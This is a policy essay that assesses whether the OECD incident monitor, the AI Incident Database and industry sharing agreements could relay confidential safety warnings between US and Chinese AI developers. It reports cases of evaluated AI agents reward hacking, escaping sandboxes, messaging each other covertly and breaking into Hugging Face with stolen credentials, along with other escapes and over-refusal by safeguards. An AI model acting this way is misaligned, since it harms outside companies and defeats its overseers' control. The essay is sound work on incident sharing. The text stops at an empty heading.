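# AI incident repositories and industry sharing agreements as a basis for a US–China safety clearinghouse

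## What would a confidential relay between American and Chinese AI developers have to do?

An AI safety clearinghouse, or relay, is a body that receives safety information from one AI developer and passes it to others under agreed rules of confidentiality and use. No such body links American and Chinese developers, though several arrangements collect, publish or share some safety information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in news reports. The AI Incident Database is a public, edited collection of reported harms and near harms. Under the G7's Hiroshima framework, organisations describe publicly how they follow a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading American AI developers, runs a private information-sharing agreement among its members. None of the four was designed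 to carry confidential warnings between American and Chinese developers. The American and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, but it runs between governments rather than developers.

A developer might want to warn a foreign competitor because the same faults turn up in many companies' models. One of them is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. In an August 2026 technical report on a break-in by its own software, OpenAI described reward hacking as present in all current frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The company had some interest in calling the fault universal, but its published work on the problem goes back a decade.

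Models also cross borders. Several Chinese developers release theirs as open weights, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes one example. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the victim of that same break-in, and its staff needed a model to sift more than 17,000 logged events. The commercial models they tried first refused, because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender's request from an attacker's. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. One case doesn't show how widely companies use such models, but here a Western company used a Chinese model in its emergency response, and any hidden flaw in the model would have become that company's problem.

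*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes how in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. In much the same way, a warning between AI developers has to benefit both sides without revealing sensitive information. Often the sender could just publish the warning, but that works badly when attackers could use the contents before anyone has fixed the fault, or when the sender is unwilling to be identified.

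### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from trying, and it ran them in an environment with no direct route to the internet. Agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped and broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that the company might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this an unprecedented cyber incident. According to its later technical report, the agents went from a foothold on a single machine to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours.

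*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the early dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Around 4 July, agents misused third-party software in OpenAI's network, overloading the software and causing an outage. OpenAI closed the hole and reported the flaw to the vendor. Within days the agents had found a new way to pass messages to one another, and between 10 and 13 July they found exposed credentials for Hugging Face and got into its systems.

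Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, told law enforcement, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring system alerted OpenAI's security staff to strange activity in their own research network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. From this evidence, the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same event.

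OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July. Two days later a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services during the attack, and that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) had reported growing calls for disclosure from within the industry on 24 July, and a week later House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to the company asking for a briefing. OpenAI published its full account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, 37 days after the two companies had made the connection. It is not publicly known whether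 OpenAI privately warned other AI developers in either country in the meantime.

The law did not force the pace. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to notify a state office of a "critical safety incident". But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it leaves out safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The state took the same view of the threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September. An OpenAI spokesperson did tell Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. For the rest, as IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out, what policymakers and the public learned depended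 on voluntary disclosure. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group.)

### Incidents, hazards and three ways to talk about them

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet. A near miss is a hazard that almost caused harm, but luck or a safeguard prevented it.

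The break-in was clearly an incident. The outage of 4 July is harder to classify because it disrupted OpenAI's own systems but was a near miss for every other company. Those companies would probably have found it more useful to hear about the outage than the break-in. However, a relay can forward a warning only if the sender recognises it as one. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach.

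People use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" almost interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, pulls them apart along four dimensions:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing, usually ahead of any particular event | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
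| Direction | Among all participants | Usually from company to authority | Depends on the event |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and affected parties |

When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials on 20 July, they were doing incident response. A filing with California would have been incident reporting. A relay would mostly do information sharing, but it would also need to handle incident notification, which means warning another party that an event has happened and may affect it. Notification does not fit neatly into the table's categories. Like a report, it is prompted by a particular event, but it is voluntary and goes to a peer.

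The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company will reasonably share less if joining a sharing forum exposes it to legal reporting duties. It also argues that near misses and other early signs belong in voluntary channels, because broad reporting mandates overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. Such mandates would bind the Forum's members, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow. Voluntary channels also let companies withhold incidents. When KQED looked at the record in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers may have had no such incidents, or may have kept quiet about them.

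### Two test messages

Two imaginary messages make it possible to compare very different institutions on the same terms.

Message A is a warning that a flaw defeats the safeguards of most leading models. Suppose a developer's testers discover that phrasing requests a certain way gets models to answer questions they should refuse, and that this works on competitors' models too. Nobody has been harmed yet, so this is a hazard. Every affected developer needs to know, preferably before anyone else does. Developers of open-weight models need to know soonest, because they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

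Message B is a warning that agents under evaluation left their test environment and attacked an outside company, as happened in the July break-in. The recipients are other developers who run similar evaluations and might find the same behaviour if they looked. They need to know that the attack happened, under what conditions, and what to check, but not the details of how the agents got in.

### What rivals can tell each other safely

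Bucknall and colleagues examined the risks of working with a rival country on technical AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead. It could also expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give a hostile participant an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared tools. The researchers weighed these risks in four areas of cooperation, and judged verification (methods of confirming claims about AI systems) and protocols (written standards and good practice) to be easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or evaluations.

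Standards for AI incidents count as protocols in their scheme. Two rivals could agree on what counts as an incident, and on which details should go to whom, by writing down what both already know. Sharing evaluations is riskier because it can reveal elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to get the best performance out of a model. The instruction to "think step by step" improved models' results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. Sharing a good elicitation technique may therefore help a rival improve its models. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to build that ability measure their progress.

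These judgements are based on reasoning rather than measurements, and they concern joint research, whereas a relay would carry alerts. The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area to future work. Still, the reasoning applies fairly well to a relay. Developers should find it easy to agree on the form of a warning, but what people write in it will cause trouble.

Message A is the more dangerous of the two to pass on because a full description of the flaw is a working attack on every model that still has it, including the sender's. At first, a recipient could make do with knowing what kind of safeguard fails, how reliably it fails, and how to ask for more detail.

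Message B is safer to share than it sounds. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that these unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents were more likely to join in the longer OpenAI let them work. A Chinese laboratory could use this information the same day to remove impossible tasks from its own tests or watch long runs more closely, without learning anything about how to break into servers.

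The relay could limit what warnings contain by requiring a form with fixed fields. The Open Skies Treaty, which Bucknall and colleagues cite for another purpose, set a similar limit on surveillance. It let rival militaries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

### Eight requirements

A relay would seem to need eight things, judging by the Forum's account of why companies hold back, the risks of dealing with a rival and the events of July.

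1. It must admit developers from both countries, as senders and as recipients. Information sharing runs on reciprocity, and a company that always gives and never receives will soon stop giving.

2. It must take reports in private. Publishing message A would arm attackers while developers were still working on a fix. OpenAI took the same precaution with the software flaws its agents had found, which it disclosed to the vendor so that the vendor could patch them.

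3. It must protect the source. The Frontier Model Forum names regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage and legal liability as the fears that stop companies from sharing. The usual remedy is de-identification, which means removing from a report whatever would reveal who sent it. Company lawyers have a fresh reason to want it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint cites OpenAI officials' own statement to the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state's grievance, though, is that OpenAI told it too little, and a relay that hid misconduct from regulators would deserve the same complaint. De-identification would also do more for message A than for message B, since few companies could have sent the second and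 a public victim narrows the field further.

4. It must be fast. The agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a committee that meets monthly is no use, and neither is a 15-day deadline. The Forum cautions that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports when they assume that someone has already found the root cause. A first warning should therefore be short, and the sender should be free to correct it later.

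5. It needs technical triage, meaning expert sorting of incoming reports by credibility, urgency and who needs them. Without it, members drown in what the Forum calls "low-value noise". Triage staff could also match reports from different senders. For several days in July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence about the same attack, and someone who could see both parts might have joined them sooner. That is a guess, since OpenAI's decisive alert came only on 19 July. Both countries' companies would have to trust these staff a great deal, because they would be reading about flaws that nobody had yet fixed.

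6. It must limit what recipients do with a warning. They may use it to test and repair their own systems, and they may not use it to attack others or to build more capable models. The Forum's agreement already confines its members to a list of safety and security purposes. Across a hostile border such a promise is easy to write and very hard to police, which is a good reason to leave the most dangerous details out of the first message.

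7. It needs a path for replies. OpenAI found out what its agents had done because Hugging Face answered a question about credentials. A developer that receives message A will want to ask which versions the sender tested, or to say that the obvious fix doesn't work. The relay has to carry that conversation in both directions without unmasking the sender.

8. It needs legal cover. The Frontier Model Forum observes that uncertainty about what companies may share can undermine sharing by itself, even among American firms. A relay between rivals would face two legal systems. Its members would need to know that a warning breaks no competition, export or secrecy rule in either country, and that sending one does not set off a reporting duty they had not expected. Lawyers are unlikely to settle such questions in the few hours that an event like the July break-in allows, so the answers have to be in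 place before the first message arrives.

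## Could the OECD's incident monitor carry private warnings?

The OECD built its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) to give policymakers evidence about the harm that AI does, and it takes that evidence from the news. Developers have no established way to send AIM a report, so it cannot currently pass a warning from one company to another. But the OECD plans to accept reports from outsiders and has published a standard form for them. Whether AIM could carry private warnings depends largely on whether developers could safely disclose sensitive information on that form.

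### From news article to public entry

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a monitoring service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into one "event". According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, AIM takes only the events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars, which leaves about 1,000 events a day.

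AIM uses two OpenAI language models to sort events. The smaller one, GPT-4o mini, reads the summary of each event and discards those that look unrelated to AI harm. The larger one, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models repeat the process on the individual articles, and the majority label determines how AIM lists the event. For example, if an event looks like an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, AIM lists it as a hazard. AIM drops an event if none of its articles describes an incident or a hazard.

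Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, and the software favours outlets that rank highly in their own countries. To catch duplicates, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini checks whether any of them describes the same event. The result goes on a public website. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the OECD may have replaced them since.

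The process runs once a day, on events between one and four days old. The delay gives newspapers time to cover a story and Event Registry time to group the coverage. This delay is acceptable for studying trends, but far too long for an event like the July break-in.

In late November 2026, the front page of the OECD's *AIM* listed about 19,438 incidents and hazards and was still labelled "beta". The OECD gives two figures for how many AIM finds each day, 10 and 30. At least 12 entries are dated 26 November, so the lower figure looks outdated.

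The OECD warns that it does not verify the articles, and the automatic steps add errors such as double counting. AIM collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The break-in at Hugging Face has at least three entries. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July, and the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) followed a week later. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), dated 23 August, also covers escapes by models from Meta and Anthropic. Counting entries would therefore give the wrong figure for how often agents escape.

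The front page has other obvious errors. An entry from November 2026 dates data breaches in South Korea to "the first ten months of 2023". Another lists AI cheating in South Korean medical exams as a hazard, although, according to its own summary, the authorities found no evidence of it.

The hazard label is also broad. Of the 20 newest entries in late November, 11 were hazards, and six of those were only warnings or forecasts, including a speech by the Pope on military AI and a bank's estimate of future job losses. Message A, the warning about a flaw that defeats the safeguards of most leading models, would probably get the same label as these entries. The label would therefore give developers little help in identifying which hazards need immediate attention.

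### What AIM picks up from China

In September 2026 the OECD let AIM's users filter articles by language, with a choice of Arabic, English, French and German. Chinese was missing, though the list of countries included China. This suggests that AIM depends heavily on what other countries' media report about China, although Event Registry may still supply some articles in Chinese.

The OECD's monitor includes events inside China once they become news. Three of its entries from eight days in April 2026 show the range. *AI-Generated Misinformation Campaigns Harm Chinese Companies* (2026) describes criminal groups that mass-produced defamatory articles about Xiaomi, Huawei and other firms until police shut down more than 8,000 accounts. *Open-Source AI Agents Cause Security Breaches and Financial Harm in China* (2026) covers data leaks, credit card theft and hijacked accounts linked to AI agents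 such as OpenClaw. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert trade in planting false data and backdoors in large models.

All of these would interest a Western developer, especially the poisoning. But none is a developer's account of a fault in its own model, which is what a relay would exist to carry. The three entries also don't show how many Chinese incidents AIM misses.

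The only case that comes close became public through Britain. During cybersecurity tests in the UK, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, exploited a configuration flaw to get out of a secure test environment and connected to the internet. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) credits an organisation called Frontier Security with revealing the incident and records no direct harm. If the same thing had happened in Moonshot's own offices, AIM could not have listed it until Moonshot, the Chinese authorities or a leak made it public.

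### What the news leaves out

American laboratories are not much more visible. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. AIM can list an event only after one of these sources has made it public and a journalist has reported it.

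Near misses are the worst covered. The outage that OpenAI's agents caused in early July happened inside the company's own network, so newspapers had nothing to report.

The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the incidents reported by the media and academics as probably a small subset of the total, because many never become public. According to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a notice from Ukraine's national repository of academic texts that summarises an OECD paper, large AI companies track and share information about incidents, but most of it stays confidential, so court rulings and press reports give a partial picture.

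That paper, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026), sorts AIM's reports into 14 thematic clusters, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It tracks each cluster's share of coverage over time. A theme's share can therefore fall even as its incidents increase, if journalists write more about other themes.

The overall trend needs the same care. In a talk at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all AI events held steady. By the autumn, it was reporting on AIM's front page that the share had fallen. Neither figure is a rate of harm per use of AI. The clusters might still help a government decide where to spend money, but they would not help a developer find out whether its safeguards have a hole, since the details it needs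 are mostly in the confidential part.

### The Common Reporting Framework

The OECD's standard form is separate from its news monitor, though the OECD wants to join the two. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for describing an incident or hazard in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They began with 88 candidates from four sources: AIM, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, and its portal for product recalls. They included ten criteria because these appeared in at least three of the four sources. The other 19 fill gaps by covering, for example, the training data or who is submitting the report.

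Seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the way the AI system relates to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The names of the AI system and its developer are optional. These rules suit a form that anyone may fill in, because readers need some way to judge whether a report is genuine. A confidential warning needs almost the opposite rules, because recipients need to know which systems are affected but not who noticed the problem.

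| Field | Mandatory? | Effect in a confidential warning |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter's role, email and affiliation | Yes | Identifies the sender outright |
| Supporting material | Yes | Logs and transcripts can reveal the sender, and may contain the attack itself |
| Title and description | Yes | Safe if short and plain |
| How the AI system relates to the incident | Yes | Safe, since the sender mostly picks from a fixed list |
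| Severity and type of harm | Yes | Safe, and helps with sorting by urgency |
| System's name and version, and its developer | No | Tells recipients whether the warning concerns them, but may point to the sender |
| Date and country | No | Narrows down the possible senders |
| System's task and degree of autonomy | No | Safe, and useful for message B |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | No | Lets recipients test their own models, but for message A amounts to a working attack |
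| Action taken | No | Useful to anyone looking for a fix |

The severity scale runs from "hazard" through "serious hazard", "incident" and "serious incident" to "disaster". It has no level for near misses, which would probably be recorded as serious hazards. Another optional field records whether several AI systems interacted, which would have applied to the July agents because they passed messages to one another.

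The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that has merged its work with the OECD's, approved the framework in December 2024, but the approval does not oblige anyone to use it. Perset and colleagues encouraged national authorities to try the framework but named none that had adopted it. The clearest user is AIM itself, which attaches some of the criteria to its news entries.

Perset and colleagues expected open submissions to be the real test of AIM. In *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a blog post about the framework, the OECD likewise promises to add reports from "stakeholders from diverse backgrounds". The methodology still describes the submission process as under development.

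### China's place at the OECD

China is not a member of the OECD. As a "key partner", it can take part in some of the organisation's work but has no seat on the governing council. China also hasn't signed up to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, the 2019 agreement that contains its AI Principles, though non-members can, as Brazil has. The closest it has come was in 2019, when it endorsed the G20's AI principles, which draw on the OECD's text.

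In the reporting framework, Perset and colleagues thank several dozen contributors by name, with their country or employer, and none is from a Chinese institution. Two of the expert group's four chairs worked for US government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. Officials from India and Brazil, which are not OECD members either, did contribute, so China's non-membership alone does not explain the absence of Chinese contributors.

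The OECD's secretariat also lacks a clear mandate to keep companies' secrets. The OECD connects its incident work to its task of helping to put the AI Principles into practice. One could stretch that task to cover voluntary reports from companies, but holding descriptions of unrepaired flaws for competing developers is a different job, and the member governments would almost certainly have to agree to it.

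Private warnings would also have little legal protection. Perset and colleagues intend the framework to help countries share information "without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property, or security laws", so those laws still apply. They set no rules on which staff may read a report, how long to keep it, or what to do when a government asks for it. Like most intergovernmental bodies, the OECD has some immunity from national courts, which would probably make its files hard to seize. But a court could still order the company that sent a report to hand over its copy.

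### The two test messages

If a developer finds the phrasing behind message A but doesn't disclose it publicly, there will be no news stories for Event Registry to group, and AIM will have no entry. If the developer publishes it, AIM will probably list the flaw as a hazard a day or more later, on a website that attackers can read as easily as other developers can. Nobody alerts the companies whose models have the flaw, and they cannot ask the sender questions through AIM.

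Open submissions would be of limited help. The sender would have to give an email address and an affiliation and attach supporting material, which for a flaw of this kind would most obviously be a transcript of the attack. Perset and colleagues do not say whether the OECD would publish every submission or hold some back. AIM's methodology also relies on OpenAI's models, and its data processing runs on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. If submissions went through the same system, a Chinese developer would be sending details of an unrepaired flaw through software from two American companies, one of which probably has the flaw in its own products. If the OECD recognized this problem, it could use other software or people to process submissions.

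Message B, about agents that leave a test environment and attack an outside company, describes what happened in the July break-in, which AIM recorded in three entries. The first entry names OpenAI and Hugging Face and gives the agents' motive, which was to cheat on a cybersecurity test. It has the date of OpenAI's public disclosure, but AIM processes only events that are at least a day old, so the entry presumably appeared no earlier than 22 July. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion six days before that.

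A Chinese laboratory that ran similar tests could have learned from the entry that such an incident was possible, but it could have learned that from any newspaper. It needed the practical details, such as the role of unsolved tasks and long runs, which OpenAI published in late August. AIM generates each summary once, when it adds the entry, so the July summary would not have included them.

AIM's entries do serve their intended readers. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a post by three guest authors on the OECD's blog on 4 December, discusses escaped agents and links to an AIM entry on agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google instead of explaining the events itself.

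### Could the OECD add a private channel?

There is a decent case for trying to send private warnings through the OECD's monitor, because the OECD has already done some of the slow work that any relay would need. It has definitions of "incident" and "hazard" that many governments helped to write, and a form that could be shortened for this purpose. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their reporting before they build separate schemes, because aligning them later would be costly. The same argument applies to a relay between companies.

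The OECD can also work with countries outside its membership. Its product recall portal holds notices from 47 jurisdictions, more than the OECD has members. Some AI developers already send the OECD reports about their safety practices under the Hiroshima framework, which it runs, though those reports are meant for publication. AIM could also help staff sort private warnings. If a report came in about agents misusing stolen credentials, staff could search AIM's 19,000 public entries for something similar and perhaps find that the two reports describe parts of the same event.

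A Chinese company might also find an intergovernmental body in Paris easier to deal with than a group of its American competitors. The advantage may be small, though, because the United States has a seat on the OECD's council and China does not. Chinese developers would be sending their most sensitive warnings to an organisation whose rules the US government, but not China's, could help change.

AIM's public entries also name Chinese AI companies. The OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (September 2026) covers American claims that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others copied American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The headline presents this as an accusation, but the summary, written by a language model, treats it as established fact, calling it "industrial-scale theft" that violates intellectual property rights.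 The OECD states that such text does not represent its official views. Even so, a lawyer at one of those companies would have good reason to advise against sending the OECD anything in confidence. The problem is likely to recur because the OECD's definition of an incident includes breaches of intellectual property law, which brings disputes over copied models within AIM's scope.

To carry private warnings, the OECD would need a unit separate from AIM. Better software and an optional name field would not be enough. The unit would need a written promise of confidentiality and technical staff who could judge whether a reported flaw was real, and China would need some say in how it was run. The OECD's member governments, including the United States, which accuses Chinese developers of theft, would have to approve all of this. The new unit would share little with AIM beyond its definitions and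 part of its reporting form.

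## Could the AI Incident Database take reports it does not publish?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is older than the OECD's monitor, and people rather than software decide what goes into it. Anyone can submit a report, which the OECD's monitor does not yet allow. But each submission must cite a source the public can read, so a developer cannot submit an unpublished incident. AIID would need a private tier to carry warnings between developers, and it is far from obvious that a project built on openness should have one.

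### A public memory of failures

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database in late 2018. He recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies were repeating the same mistakes with AI because nobody had built a shared record of them. He modeled the database on aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the database's definitions page, partly because the industry keeps studying its own failures.

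AIID copied only part of that model. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how the US National Transportation Safety Board's public records are based on long investigations by specialist teams. AIID has no investigators. Its editors work from what journalists, courts, regulators and companies have already published, and they record allegations without deciding whether they are true.

The database opened to the public in 2020. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, helped at first, and McGregor and others later founded a charity, the Responsible AI Collaborative, to run it. The database's *About* page lists three voting board members, none of whom works for a government or an AI laboratory, and only two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. Atherton had contributed 902 new incidents by July 2026, more than half of those then in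 the database.

The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes, provides engineers for the database. Other support has included a $100,000 grant from Open Philanthropy and an award from the Mozilla Foundation's technology fund. Money is evidently a concern, since McGregor began a series of posts on the project's needs in January with *Funding the AIID* (2026).

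In mid-November 2026 the newest entry on the AI Incident Database's home page was Incident 1828. The total may be slightly lower, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. The title of McGregor's May talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), suggests that the archive then held about that many source documents. The database is growing faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that editors added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, and Atherton counted 148 between May and July. Editors had assigned another 210 numbers by mid-November. Like the OECD's counts, these figures are a poor guide to how often AI does harm.

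### From a link to a numbered incident

Suppose a company announces on its website that an AI agent deleted a customer's files. Anyone may submit the announcement to AIID, which calls such source documents "reports". The form has fields for the document's web address, title, author, date and full text. Submitters need not give their names, and "Anonymous" is the second most prolific contributor on the leaderboard.

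An editor first checks whether AIID already has a record of the same event. For a new record, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets five tests: a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the two, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. The causal link holds if the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI. The evidence must include at least one source that supports the essential facts, and the editors prefer one that anyone can read for free.

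If the event passes, it gets an incident number. The editor writes a summary of about 500 characters, using words such as "reportedly" for disputed facts, and fills in fields for the alleged developer, the user or operator, the people harmed and the system. Later reports about the event, including lawsuits, regulators' notices and apologies, go under the same number. News stories about the July break-in therefore belong in one record, whereas the OECD's monitor produced at least three. If the same system later causes similar harm for similar reasons, the editors can record the new event as a "variant" of the old one.

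An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank clerk who stops a customer from paying a scammer. If the system's own safeguard worked as designed, the event usually does not count. The database puts hazards that have not yet led to any event in a separate category, "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explained in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that a backlog of issues had built up in the review queue because they did not fit the definition of an incident.

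Applied to the kinds of event that a developer might want to warn others about, the rules work out roughly like this:

| Event, once someone has made it public | Likely treatment by AIID |
|---|---|
| Agents leave a test and break into another company | Incident |
| Agents reach another company's network, and its staff cut them off before they do damage | Incident, as near harm |
| Agents try to leave a test, and the test's own controls stop them | Usually not an incident |
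| Testers find a phrasing that defeats many models' safeguards, but nobody has used it to do harm | Issue |
| Agents overload software on the developer's own network and cause a short outage | Out of scope, unless the outage had serious effects |

The 4 July outage at OpenAI was valuable as an early warning, but it would probably have failed these tests even if OpenAI had announced it the same day.

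### Classifying what went wrong

Once an incident has a number, outside groups can add their own classifications. The best known is the AI Harm Taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It separates tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms and is much harder to confirm. It also distinguishes harm that occurred from near misses and issues, and records details such as sector and location.

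Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the system's goal, how it worked and the technical fault that caused the failure. Annotators mark each finding as "known" or "potential" and keep the text that supports it.

Classifying incidents is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reports that when AIID had just over 750 incidents, annotators had applied CSET's scheme to 214 of them and a second scheme to 188. CSET revised its definitions and examples repeatedly, but annotators still disagreed about the same incidents. Researchers at MIT now use language models to sort AIID's reports under five taxonomies, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial comparing eight models with two expert reviewers. The researchers could build the tracker without asking any company for data because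 AIID's reports are public.

### AIAAIC, and what both collections miss

The database most similar to AIID is AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the two using data from May 2024, when AIAAIC had 905 incidents and AIID had 657. Both accepted reports from anyone and reviewed them before publication, and neither offered any incentive to report. They shared only six fields: number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. AIID also recorded who was harmed, while AIAAIC recorded the country, sector, technology and purpose.

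AIAAIC kept its contributors' details private and showed its data on harms only to premium members. So a repository of this kind can withhold some information, but restricting access to an analysis of public events is much easier than keeping an unrepaired flaw secret.

Both collections lean heavily towards the United States. Agarwal and Nene found that 47 per cent of AIAAIC's incidents were American and 6 per cent, or 53 incidents, were Chinese. AIID had no country field, but the six companies that appeared most often as deployers were all American (Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise). Its most common sources were English-language outlets, with the Guardian first. The study did not count Chinese developers in AIID, and AIAAIC's 53 Chinese incidents are only a rough substitute for that count because they include foreign systems that caused problems in China.

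AIID editors Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably overrepresents rich countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and underrepresents harm inside private organisations. They urge editors to search local outlets and sources in other languages, and in mid-November the home page featured notices from a Slovenian medical association and a Japanese city.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) said that AIID and similar databases covered only tangible harm from deployed systems and did not track vulnerabilities or near misses. That was a little unfair to AIID, which includes near harm in its definition of an incident and had a category for issues. But the criticism was correct for the material that matters most to a relay, because much of what developers learn about dangerous behaviour comes from tests before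 release, and AIID's rules presumptively exclude errors that stay inside testing.

### Have developers ever used it to report their own incidents?

No developer is known to have given AIID an incident that the developer had not already made public. People who have worked at Google and Microsoft are among the larger contributors, but AIID credits them as individuals. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would collect and share their own incident data, with AIID as one member of a larger network. He wrote in June that, after eight years, this network had not materialised as he had hoped.

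McGregor blames the law, because a company that writes down how its product hurt someone may have to hand that document to the person's lawyers. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He does not suggest that they send the records to AIID, although he would have more reason than anyone to ask.

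Some developers now disclose more, but they decide what to disclose and when. In September OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended, and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). It disclosed another four in October. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI rated two of these "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. AIID can archive such disclosures, but by then any developer can already read them.

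### What a private tier would need

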